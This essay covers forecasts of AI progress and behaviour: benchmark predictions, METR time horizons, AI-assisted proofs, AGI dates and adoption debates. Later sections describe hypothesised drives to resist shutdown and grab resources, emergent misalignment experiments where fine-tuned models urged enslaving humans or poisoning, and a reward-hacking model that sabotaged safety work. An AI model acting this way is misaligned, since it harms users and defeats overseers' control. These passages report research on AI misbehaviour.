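Around the start of 2025, the AI Digest, a website about AI progress, asked 421 people to forecast where AI would stand at the end of the year. It recruited them mostly through social media and its newsletter. About three-quarters had some experience in AI, usually five years or less. The group expected unusually fast progress, with half predicting that machines would be able to do every job better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Epoch AI, a research group, compared the group's median forecasts with the results.

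| Measure | Starting value | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing faults in software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
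| Americans who call technology the top national problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% |

The median forecast was almost exactly right on FrontierMath and on RE-Bench, where human experts score 1. The largest error on a benchmark was 20 percentage points, on Cybench. Respondents who explained their Cybench forecasts tended to stress how hard the tasks were instead of extending the trend. Many also thought developers would be reluctant to report high hacking scores.

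The forecasters did worse on questions that weren't about benchmarks. They gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' ability to help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons from medium to high, and it did. Nobody could score a similar question about persuasion, because OpenAI dropped the category.

Revenue was nearly double the forecast. Part of the error came from the starting figure of $4.7 billion, which was too low because it included an OpenAI number from August 2024. By December the companies' combined rate was about $6.4 billion. But respondents also underestimated growth. Many expected revenue to double or triple, which would have brought it to at most $19.2 billion from the correct starting figure, but it grew 4.8-fold.

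Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, argues that total revenue keeps accelerating because Anthropic is growing faster than OpenAI and makes up more of the total each year. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. At the end of 2024, OpenAI's revenue was running at about $5.5 billion a year and Anthropic's at $0.9 billion. Growth of 3.5-fold and tenfold would take them to $19.3 billion and $9 billion a year later, or about $28 billion together, which is 4.4 times the starting total. At the same rates, the total would grow 5.6-fold the year after. Extending the two companies' trends separately would therefore have come close to the true figure, but a forecaster would have had to believe that Anthropic could grow tenfold again.

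### How METR measures time horizons

A benchmark stops being useful for extrapolation once AI systems score near 100%. METR, a non-profit group that evaluates AI, tried to get round this by measuring the difficulty of tasks in human working time. A system's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, that it completes at a given success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the method:

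1. METR pays skilled people to do tasks in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. For some tasks it has only an estimate.
2. An AI system attempts each task six times.
3. METR fits an S-shaped curve to the results, which gives the chance of success on a task that takes a person a time t. In its simplest form the curve is

p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^b),

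where b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. At t = h the chance is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is the time at which p = 0.8, which works out as h/4^(1/b). If b is 1, a system with a 50% horizon of four hours has an 80% horizon of only one hour.

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person two hours. The system usually finishes them several times faster. Its even chance of success is an average over such tasks, and the chance varies widely from one task to another. When METR put GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes, the model always solved about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, and it never solved another third.

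METR found that the horizon had grown roughly exponentially since 2019. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* reported that the growth rate depends on which years a forecaster uses. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about 5 hours 20 minutes in November 2025. The table applies each rate to that figure to project when the horizon would reach one working month, or 167 hours.

| Models included | Doubling time | Growth in a year | One working month |
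|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold | July 2028 |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold | September 2027 |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold | February 2027 |

The measured rate of progress also depends on the choice of tasks. For models since 2023, the doubling time was 165 days with METR's older collection of tasks and 131 days with its newer one. The newer collection lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made progress over the same period look faster.

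### Cotra's forecast for 2026

Ajeya Cotra, who came third among the 421 forecasters in the AI Digest survey, published her forecasts for 2026 on 14 January. The long-run trend implied a 50% horizon of a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. Because progress seemed to have sped up, she raised her median to 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40.

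Within weeks, Cotra thought her forecast was much too low, as she explained in Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026). Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.6, and METR estimated its horizon at about 12 hours. That was still below her range, so it didn't refute her forecast, but one more doubling would reach her median, and more than ten months remained. Even at the slow rate of one doubling every 196 days, 12 hours in February would become 36 by the end of December, and at one every 89 days it would become almost 140. Her new guess was over 100 hours.

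The estimate of 12 hours was very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR's collection had 19 software engineering tasks that take people more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. Because the model always failed on so few tasks, METR could hardly tell a 20-hour system from a 60-hour one. The human times for long tasks are also uncertain, because METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks in the whole collection that last eight hours or more.

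On 8 May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Cotra had put about 80% of her probability above 15 hours. Her forecast may never get a proper score, because METR can't reliably measure most of the range she thought likely with these tasks.

The 80% horizon is shorter and so remains easier to measure. In April 2026 the best score was 1.5 hours. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), whose spring survey gave 2050 as the date for AGI, forecast that the best score would rise by the end of the year to 3.4 hours (the experts' median) or 3.5 hours (the superforecasters' median). The Forecasting Research Institute notes that Mythos reached 3 hours 6 minutes while the survey was still open. The experts did not expect an 80% horizon of eight hours until 2030, although if the horizon doubled every 131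 days, it would grow from Mythos's score to about 150 hours in two years.

Adding harder tasks would extend the measure, but Cotra doubts that the concept works for very long tasks. A manager can divide a project that would take one person a year into many shorter jobs, whereas six people can't usefully share an hour of debugging. If AI systems can reliably do the shorter jobs and manage the division, their horizon could suddenly become very long. A colleague of hers suggested instead measuring how long a large team would need. METR now says AI abilities relevant to research are "getting harder to measure".

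Cotra also gave a 10% chance that AI would do all the work of AI research by the end of 2026. In February she still thought this unlikely because AI lacked research judgement and creativity, but she could no longer find a trend that ruled it out.

### Faster research at Anthropic

If AI speeds up AI research, the doubling time will change. METR investigated this at Anthropic from August to October 2026, with access to staff and internal data. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

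According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR would not be surprised if the true pace were 1.3 or 3 times the old one. A level of ability that was ten years away at the old pace would be five years away at twice that pace, 7.7 years away at 1.3 times and 3.3 years away at three times. These figures assume that the pace stays the same, but METR's guess that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration gives some reason to expect it to rise further.

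METR relied partly on an index that combines Anthropic's scores on many benchmarks. The index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, but other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. With models from all developers included, the figure was 1.4. Anthropic's earlier models may have been better than their scores suggested, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was. Its models may instead be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are.

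Other people can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help competitors. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) also simplified the conclusion. It reported that the company was developing its AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier, without the restriction to well-specified tasks in its opening summary.

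Anthropic reported that its contributors added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated from this figure that AI coding tools had more than doubled the useful output of each Anthropic researcher. He assumed that a line of code was worth as much as before, and some of his METR colleagues did not accept his conclusion.

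Even after the fact, it can be hard to say when AI passed a given point. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from models that existed in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

### The Riemann hypothesis and the other prize problems

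The proof of the Riemann hypothesis was hard to forecast by any method, because nobody had a series of scores that led up to it. In August 2026, *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* (Howlett) reported that Claude could not prove the hypothesis but had made significant progress on a related problem. Three months later, when Metaculus forecasters still expected a proof around 2035, Alpöge announced that he and Claude had found one. *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* (Häggström, 2026) called the announcement a huge surprise, even after the year's earlier results in mathematics.

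At dinner the evening before, Aaronson said that nobody should be sure the proof was still years away. His remark was sensible but can't be scored, because he gave no probability. A reader of his blog had bet a penny that someone would settle the hypothesis by the end of 2027. The reader won, but this is weak evidence of forecasting skill, because the blog has many readers and those who lose such bets seldom report it.

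Claude did badly at forecasting its own success. Mowshowitz reports that it gave a 0.05% chance of a proof within about 40 days and called anything above 0.5% badly miscalibrated. If the median date is nine years away and the chance is the same every day, the chance for any 40 days is about 0.8%, roughly 17 times Claude's figure. Its worst mistake, as it later acknowledged, was to overlook that someone might be asking because the proof already existed.

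In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for a solution to each of seven Millennium Prize Problems, including the Riemann hypothesis. In August and September 2025, LEAP asked 277 experts for the probability that AI would "solve or substantially assist in solving a Millennium Prize Problem in mathematics". LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports median answers of 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. For 2040, a quarter of the experts answered 30% or below and another quarter answered 81% or above.

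AI solved the first of these problems about a year later. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, OpenAI announced on 8 September 2026 that 10,000 AI agents had resolved the Navier–Stokes problem. The agents found a case in which the equations, which describe how fluids flow, break down.

The experts may still get a good score for 2027 because of how the question resolves. *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, the Forecasting Research Institute's interview with Dan Mayland, explains that a problem counts as solved only when the Clay Institute says so. The Clay Institute's rules require publication, general acceptance by mathematicians and a wait of at least two years. Mayland realised that this nearly ruled out 2027 and gave it 2%. If the question resolves as "no", the experts' 10% will get an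 excellent Brier score of 0.01. If the question had been about the mathematics instead of the Clay Institute's ruling, the same 10% would have scored 0.81.

LEAP's question for 2030 is still open, but it could also resolve as "no". MathWorld reports that on 11 September the Clay Institute called the Navier–Stokes problem "apparently" settled but awarded no prize. In the one earlier case, the Poincaré conjecture, the Institute waited about seven years after publication, and a similar wait would end in 2033. The Institute may have several results to weigh, since *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster announced a stronger Navier–Stokes solution on the same day as the Riemann proof.

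LEAP also required AI to have "substantially assisted", which meant five specialists would have to agree that its part was "original, important, and likely could not have been produced without the AI". Claude's part in the Riemann proof should easily pass. It would fail the stricter condition in Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024), because Alpöge guided the work. That question also requires publication in a peer-reviewed journal. In mid-2026, its 17 forecasters gave a median date of December 2035 and a 26.5% chance of a result before 2030.

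Another Metaculus question, by isinlor (2020), was about who would solve the next Millennium problem, not when. In November 2025, forecasters gave a 38% chance that an AI would solve it.

LEAP's experts explained their reasons, so we can see which kinds of evidence supported the right forecast. Those with low forecasts often relied on history: one of the seven prize problems had been solved in 25 years, a rate of 4% a year. At that rate, the chance that anyone solves another by the end of 2030, with or without AI, is about 19%, almost exactly the experts' median for AI alone. Many also argued that Olympiad problems can be solved with known techniques, while the prize problems need new concepts.

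People with high forecasts more often cited AI's rapid gains in mathematics and a statement by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. In January 2025 he had said that his company and a group of mathematicians might solve one of the problems, later identified as Navier–Stokes, within a year and a half. OpenAI solved it after 20 months, so Hassabis was nearly right about the date but wrong about the company. Mayland called the statement the biggest influence on his forecasts of 40% by 2030 and 80% by 2040. It gave Mayland some inside information, because Hassabis had seen research that outsiders hadn't. But the heads of AI companies make many confident forecasts that fail, and in 2025 Mayland had no sure way to know that this one was different.

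### Current dates for AGI

The three questions below show how much the definition of AGI varies.

| Forecasters and date | What must happen | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts, spring 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AI beats top professionals at nearly all non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost | 50% by 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
| LEAP superforecasters, spring 2026 | The same | 50% by 2047, on the same condition |
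| AI Digest respondents, around the start of 2025 | Unaided machines do every task better and more cheaply than workers | 50% by 2030, 90% by 2040 |
| Tournament participants, 2022 | The philosopher Nick Bostrom affirms that AGI exists | By 2030: superforecasters 1%, experts 9% |

LEAP's definition requires AI to succeed in every mainly non-physical occupation, so falling short in just one would delay the date. This helps explain why LEAP's date is late, but not why the AI Digest group's is 20 years earlier. The AI Digest group used an even stricter definition, which covers every task and apparently includes physical work, so the two groups must disagree about the technology itself.

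The heads of the leading AI companies have given even earlier dates, which *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) summarises as human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029. The paper contrasts this with the 23% chance it says experts gave to "rapid" progress by 2030, but the experts were predicting what share of the panel would choose "rapid" as the best description. The figure is not a probability of rapid progress, because a person could be certain that 23% would choose "rapid" and that most would not.

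The loosest forecasts don't define the event they predict. In November 2026 Aaronson recalled telling his wife that many of the smartest people he knew expected AI to start improving itself, and the known world to end, within 12 to 18 months.

LEAP's latest AGI dates, including the 2050 forecast, come from April and May 2026. Experts gave them before the Navier–Stokes and Riemann results, the events most likely to have changed their minds, so 2050 may not reflect their views at the end of 2026.

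### Disagreement about the trend and about its meaning

People who disagree about when AGI will arrive may expect different benchmark trends, or they may expect the same trend and disagree about what it measures. The AI Digest survey gives some evidence for both. Respondents who expected machines to outdo people by 2030 forecast higher benchmark scores than the rest, but the two groups were about equally accurate for 2025. Epoch AI points out that a person can expect rapid gains on benchmarks and still put AGI decades away. Its example is Eli Lifland, whose median date for AGI was around 2031, and Ege Erdil, who has argued for a date several decades off. A crucial difference between them is how much they think benchmarks reveal about progress towards AGI.

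METR's measurements give reasons to doubt that its results apply to most jobs. Its tasks are self-contained and have clear goals that a computer can check, while most jobs involve other people and unclear standards of success. AI systems did worse on the messier tasks, and their performance dropped substantially when METR judged their work as a whole instead of by automatic tests. METR expects time horizons for different kinds of valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude.

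Yet a gap of that size would move the forecast date by only a few years. Suppose one forecaster expects AGI when the horizon on METR's tasks reaches a working month, and another thinks real work is so much messier that the horizon must be 1,000 times longer. A factor of 1,000 is about ten doublings. The second forecaster's date would therefore be about three and a half years later if each doubling takes 131 days, and less than five and a half years later if each takes 196.

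The second forecaster needs a further belief to arrive at 2050. She might expect the trend to slow, perhaps because developers run short of money, chips or electricity. Or she might think that some abilities a professional needs, such as judgement in unfamiliar situations, aren't following this trend. METR has found similar exponential growth in several other fields, which is some evidence against this, but researchers can only measure fields where they can score the answers. The Riemann proof doesn't settle the question either, because Lean could check every step.

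Revenue is one measure of AI progress that doesn't depend on tidy tasks, because customers pay for help with whatever work they have. In 2025 it grew much faster than even the AI Digest's bullish respondents expected. This is evidence that AI is improving at more than tests, but revenue doesn't measure how close AI is to doing a whole job, because customers will pay for a tool that does part of one. Epoch AI suggests collecting more records of AI's effects outside the laboratory, partly because its forecasters did worst where they had little good data to extrapolate from.

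## What it will do: predicting behaviour and effects

A forecaster who knew exactly when AGI would arrive would still have to predict what would happen next, which depends on how the system behaves and what people do with it. For example, even a program that reads X-rays perfectly won't change how a hospital works unless the hospital buys it.

### Predicting the win but not the moves

A weak player can predict that a strong chess program will win, as Deutsch pointed out. In *Belief in Intelligence*, from Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky examines what such a prediction depends on. He imagines Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, playing an ordinary grandmaster. Yudkowsky isn't good enough at chess to tell their play apart. He could only guess that either player would make the move that looked best to him, so his guess would be the same for both. Yet he confidently expects Kasparov to win.

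Chess players can put a number on this. The Elo system rates players from their past results, and a player rated R_A should score on average

E = 1/(1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

points a game against a player rated R_B, with a draw worth half a point. Kasparov's highest rating was 2851, so against a grandmaster rated 2500 he should average 0.88. The formula includes nothing about openings or tactics.

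Yudkowsky can make this forecast because he knows what Kasparov is trying to do and has good evidence that Kasparov can do it. He compares the situation to a friend driving him to the airport through an unfamiliar city. He can't predict a single turn, but he knows that the friend knows the roads and wants him to catch his flight.

The outcome of a game can get easier to predict as a player gets stronger. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* considers AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess without studying human games. Its author would bet a life's savings that AlphaZero would win 100 games before losing one to all the world's grandmasters working together and making one move a day. For that bet just to be fair at equal stakes, AlphaZero would have to win 99.3% of the games that didn't end in a draw.

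A forecaster knows a chess program's goal from the rules of chess, but has no similar way to know what a general-purpose AI is trying to do. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that assuming we know its goal begs the question, because we would have to work out the goal from its behaviour. They imagine a robot that engineers have trained to find a red square in a maze. It may have learned to solve mazes or to prefer red floors, and if it prefers red floors, it might start painting the ground once it has access to red paint. The robot would behave the same way in the maze either way, so the engineers couldn't tell which goal it had by watching it there.

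They also argue that no simple method could predict a highly intelligent system, because the system could apply the method to itself. Like Popper's argument that a predictor can't predict its own future results, this rules out only predictions made with certainty. Kasparov, for example, could predict that he would beat a beginner without first working out his own moves.

### Different goals, similar means

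In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) describes three ways to predict what a very intelligent machine would do. If its designers succeed in giving it a goal, we can expect it to pursue that goal. If they build it by copying a human brain, it may keep that person's motives. Even if nobody knows its goal, we may be able to predict some of its intermediate aims, because they would help with almost any goal.

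The computer scientist Steve Omohundro had already made this last argument using a robot whose only goal is to win at chess. It will resist being switched off, because it would then win no more games. It will try to get more computing power so that it can play better, without caring whom it harms. It will also protect its goal, since a robot with a different goal would win fewer games. Nothing in this reasoning is specific to chess. In *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), he compared the result to "a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess". His forecast was conditional, however, as the abstract of *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) describes these drives as tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted".

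Bostrom listed five such aims: survival, keeping the same goals, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources. He thought that even a machine whose only goal was to make 32 paperclips might keep acquiring resources. It could use them to check again and again that it had made 32, as long as the checking didn't interfere with its goal. He stressed that only the aims are predictable, because a superintelligent machine might pursue them in ways that would never occur to us.

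We can sometimes predict a machine's choice without knowing its goal, if one option leaves far more outcomes open than the other. Suppose a machine ranks 100 possible outcomes in an order we don't know, and every order is equally likely. One option leads to a single outcome, and the other lets the machine choose among the remaining 99. There is a 99% chance that its top-ranked outcome is among the 99, so we can predict that it will take the second option. But if each option leads to 50 outcomes, we can do no better than a coin toss.

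*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion with a more general model. Tarsney finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals, but shows that in many situations nobody can rank a machine's options by power without knowing its goals. The claim is more useful for predicting the behaviour of a machine that has a good chance of gaining almost absolute power, as with the door to 99 outcomes. Tarsney reports that Gallow, another philosopher who has tested the argument with decision theory, accepts that some aims are useful for most goals but doesn't think power-seeking is one of them.

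Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that an agent won't necessarily pursue something just because it would be useful. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. To predict a catastrophe, a forecaster must show that many machines would seek power so single-mindedly that they would permanently disempower humanity. Thorstad finds that neither the informal arguments nor the mathematical theorems show this.

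He accepts that training can produce the wrong goal. In one experiment, a program that researchers had trained to open chests with keys went on collecting keys and ignored the chests. But he thinks such mistakes become less likely as systems learn from more varied data. He asked GPT-4o to imagine that its only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is good evidence that the model knows what people consider wrong, but only weak evidence of what it would do, because a system that had only learned to give answers people approve of would have said the same.

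### Whether AI systems pursue goals consistently

Omohundro expected advanced machines to have consistent goals because inconsistent ones waste resources. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis could keep paying to travel in a circle. Omohundro thought a machine that could improve itself would remove such faults. Bostrom was less sure, since an agent that rarely meets anyone who would exploit its inconsistencies loses little by keeping them.

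Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested how consistent current models are when they make mistakes. They gave each model the same question or task at least 30 times and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

A model's error is all bias if it gives the same wrong answer every time, as a machine pursuing the wrong goal would, and partly variance if its answers change between attempts. On science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, the share of error due to variance grew as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Larger models in one family were more consistent than smaller ones on easy questions, but seemed less consistent on the hardest. Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI will probably look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

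A model isn't less capable of pursuing a goal just because variance makes up more of its error. Suppose a small model has an error of 0.40, half of it variance, and a large model has an error of 0.10, of which 80% is variance. The large model has less bias (0.02 compared with 0.20) and less variance (0.08 compared with 0.20). Developers can also reduce variance by averaging several answers. If variance is half the error, averaging eight answers cuts its share to 11%. Developers can't average actions that can't be undone, which is one reason the researchers still expect accidents.

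The tasks mostly had known right answers, and the researchers didn't search for hidden goals. They warn that bias could dominate if developers reward the wrong behaviour in training. Their results therefore give reason to doubt that the models of 2025 had the stable goals Omohundro assumed, but they don't show that later models will lack such goals.

### Vinge's limit

The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge thought that forecasting would break down altogether once superhuman intelligence was created. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), he called this "a point where our models must be discarded" and compared it to the rise of humans among animals, which could adapt only as fast as natural selection allowed. He wrote that science-fiction writers already felt "an opaque wall across the future". He still estimated when the change would happen, saying he would be surprised if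 superhuman intelligence came before 2005 or after 2030.

In a 1998 debate on the Extropians email list, the programmer Hal Finney questioned the common comparison between people facing superhuman minds and insects facing people. A butterfly understands nothing about human society, but it flies away from large animals, including people, which is often the right response. Finney thought that people might likewise predict a few simple things about minds far beyond their own. But fleeing does not protect a butterfly from insecticide. Butterflies also evolved this response over millions of years among large animals, whereas people have no experience of superhuman machines.

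In the debate, Vinge made a more modest claim than in his essay, saying only that progress would become "qualitatively less understandable". He also ranked several scenarios by likelihood and judged a very sudden change the most likely.

AlphaZero is another reason to doubt the stronger version. It plays chess far better than we do, which makes the result of a game against us easier to predict. Prediction becomes difficult when we don't know the machine's goal, or when it can act in ways nobody has listed.

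### The insecure-code experiment

In February 2025, Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues reported a result that surprised specialists in AI behaviour. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025), they gave GPT-4o extra training on 6,000 examples of flawed coding help. In each example, a user asked for a piece of code, such as a function to copy a file, and an assistant supplied code with a security flaw without mentioning the flaw.

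As expected, the model now wrote insecure code, but it also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. It wrote that AI should enslave humans, and when a user complained about her husband, it suggested baking him muffins with antifreeze. It gave such answers 20% of the time on a selected set of questions and 5.9% of the time on a larger set. The original GPT-4o almost never did. The researchers called the effect emergent misalignment.

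They also ran controls to find the cause. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that training on secure code didn't have this effect, and neither did training on insecure code that the user had requested for educational purposes. The effect therefore depended on the assistant giving insecure code to someone who hadn't asked for it.

Before publishing, the team surveyed researchers who didn't know the results. *On Emergent Misalignment* quotes Evans's report that these researchers had not expected the results. In 80,000 Hours' *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*, he described the survey as small and said he knew of no theory that had predicted the effect. The survey was still worth doing, because after publication a number of people said they had expected the effect.

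Thorstad had also asked GPT-4o his question about tumours, and he took its refusal as evidence that it wouldn't give harmful answers. Training on a few thousand examples of code was enough to make the same model give answers of that kind. But the altered model didn't behave like Omohundro's chess robot either. It gave harmless answers most of the time, and Evans described its responses as "not coherent".

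A later experiment at Anthropic was closer to ordinary AI development. Evans explains that researchers trained a model on programming tasks, some of which it could pass by cheating. As it learned to cheat, it also began to behave badly in ways unrelated to programming. When the researchers used it on a real safety project, it tried to sabotage the work.

### Explanations after the fact

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI offered an explanation in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They used a second network to split GPT-4o's internal activity into separate features, and looked for those that became more active after bad training. One corresponded to toxic characters. When the researchers strengthened it in the normal GPT-4o, the model gave malicious answers, and when they weakened it in the altered models, those models gave fewer. They could also undo the effect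 of the insecure code by training them on about 200 harmless examples.

Evans suggests that a model's whole character might change because a generally malicious character may be easier to learn. The text that a model learns from contains many people who are generally malicious, but hardly anyone who is kind and honest about everything except Python code.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, dispute this account. Before the bad training, they compared the model's internal activity on each test question with its activity on the training examples. The more similar the two were, the worse the answer tended to be after training. The average rank correlation between distance and malice was −0.73, where −1 would mean that malice always fell as distance rose. They found no such pattern when they told a normal model to act evil, so they think the training does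 something other than switch the model to an evil persona. They also rewrote datasets from advice into code, or the reverse, while keeping the content, which cut the rate of bad answers by about half.

Li and colleagues' measure lets developers forecast which questions are most likely to get bad answers, which nobody could do in 2025. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) also predicted a model's later answers from its internal activity before the extra training. As with emergent abilities, the effect became easier to predict once researchers knew what to measure. But Li and colleagues report the correlation for the network layer that gave the best result, which they could identify only after training. A developer would also need a reason to suspect the training data.

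The effect depends on details that seem unimportant. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few good examples appeared to cure misaligned models almost at once, largely because the good and bad examples differed in length. When the researchers made the lengths similar, the quick cure disappeared. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), the rate of bad answers ranged from 17% to 35% depending on the model and the subject of the training data.

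### Collingridge's dilemma

Betley's team discovered the problem in a laboratory, where they could stop using the model. A technology that millions of people depend on is much harder to withdraw. David Collingridge described this dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can easily change it but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, changing it has become slow and expensive.

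In 1928, for example, chemists developed chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) as refrigerants because the existing ones were poisonous or flammable. In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. By then manufacturers were using them worldwide in refrigerators, air conditioners and spray cans. Governments did not agree to cut production until 1987.

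But knowing about a danger early doesn't always prevent harm. American health experts warned about lead in petrol in 1925, two years after it went on sale, but the United States didn't ban it completely for road vehicles until 1996. Collingridge advised choosing technologies that are easy to change, so that people can correct mistakes they failed to foresee.

### Hinton and the radiologists

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it obvious that AI would do better than radiologists within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten. His forecast was about what AI would be able to do, and his advice assumed that this ability would determine what happened to radiologists' jobs.

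The forecast of AI's ability was roughly right for some kinds of image. In 2020 Scott McKinney and colleagues at Google reported that an AI system had beaten six radiologists at finding breast cancer in a set of old mammograms. A Swedish trial then tested AI in actual screening, randomly assigning about 106,000 women either to the usual reading by two radiologists or to a method in which a second radiologist read only the images that AI rated most likely to show cancer.

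Gommers and colleagues published the trial's full results in *The Lancet* in January 2026. Screening with AI found 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and caused no more false alarms. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12% less common, though this difference could be due to chance. Earlier results from the trial showed that AI cut the number of readings by 44%. At least one radiologist read every mammogram, so the trial didn't test whether AI could work alone.

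Yet the number of radiologists has grown. The number treating patients under Medicare, the American public insurance scheme for older people, rose 17% between 2014 and 2023, from 30,723 to 36,024, according to the Neiman Health Policy Institute. In 2025 American hospitals offered a record number of radiology training places. Hinton told the *New York Times* that year that he had spoken too broadly in 2016. He said he had meant only image analysis, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

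One reason is that radiologists do more than read images. A study of hospital radiologists in Vancouver found that they spent about 36% of their time reading images and the rest on work such as procedures, teaching and talking to other doctors. If AI cut reading time by 44%, it would save 0.36 × 0.44, or about 16% of their working time. Hospitals would then need as many radiologists as before if the number of scans rose by 19% (1/0.84 = 1.19). The saving may be smaller in the United States, where one radiologist usually reads each mammogram, so there is no second reading to drop.

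To forecast the number of jobs, Hinton would have needed to know how radiologists spend their time, how many more scans doctors would order, and who would be legally responsible for a missed cancer. He could not have learned any of this from a better forecast of the AI's accuracy.

### Slow diffusion or rapid change

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect most work to change as slowly as radiology has. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish between inventing AI methods, developing useful products and adopting those products. They think adoption will take decades, because organisations must change how they work and mistakes in fields like medicine are dangerous.

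Electricity is one example. Thomas Edison opened his first power stations in 1882, but electric motors supplied only about 5% of the mechanical power in American factories in 1900, and about half by 1920. Factory owners who replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor gained little. The big gains came when owners gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building around the flow of work.

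Narayanan and Kapoor also cite a program for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases when independent researchers checked it at a hospital. For AI use, they cite an August 2024 survey of American adults. About 40% had used generative AI, but it assisted with only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours.

Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues took the opposite view in *AI 2027*, a scenario published the same month in which AI takes over AI research, progress accelerates and machines far exceed people by the end of 2027. They rely on the rapid growth of METR's time horizons and on the fact that an AI company can use its own models without waiting for a regulator or a customer. METR's later estimate that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before supports this part of their argument, but it is little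 evidence of how soon hospitals or courts will use those models.

People can also adopt software much faster than electric motors, because they already have computers and internet access. ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users by July 2025, less than three years after its release, and AI companies' revenue that year grew far faster than forecasters expected. Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that the user count includes people who ask only one question a week.

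Early evidence on jobs is mixed. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard studied 25,000 Danish workers in occupations exposed to AI, and in 2025 they ruled out average effects on pay or hours larger than 1%. The same year, Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues examined American payroll records and found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed ones. The two findings are compatible, because firms can hire fewer beginners without changing the pay or hours of existing staff. Neither study covers the much stronger models of 2026.

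The argument had already come up in the 1998 debate with Vinge, when Finney suggested that laboratories might one day produce new ideas far faster than society could absorb them. Hanson answered that there had always been more ideas than people could put into practice.

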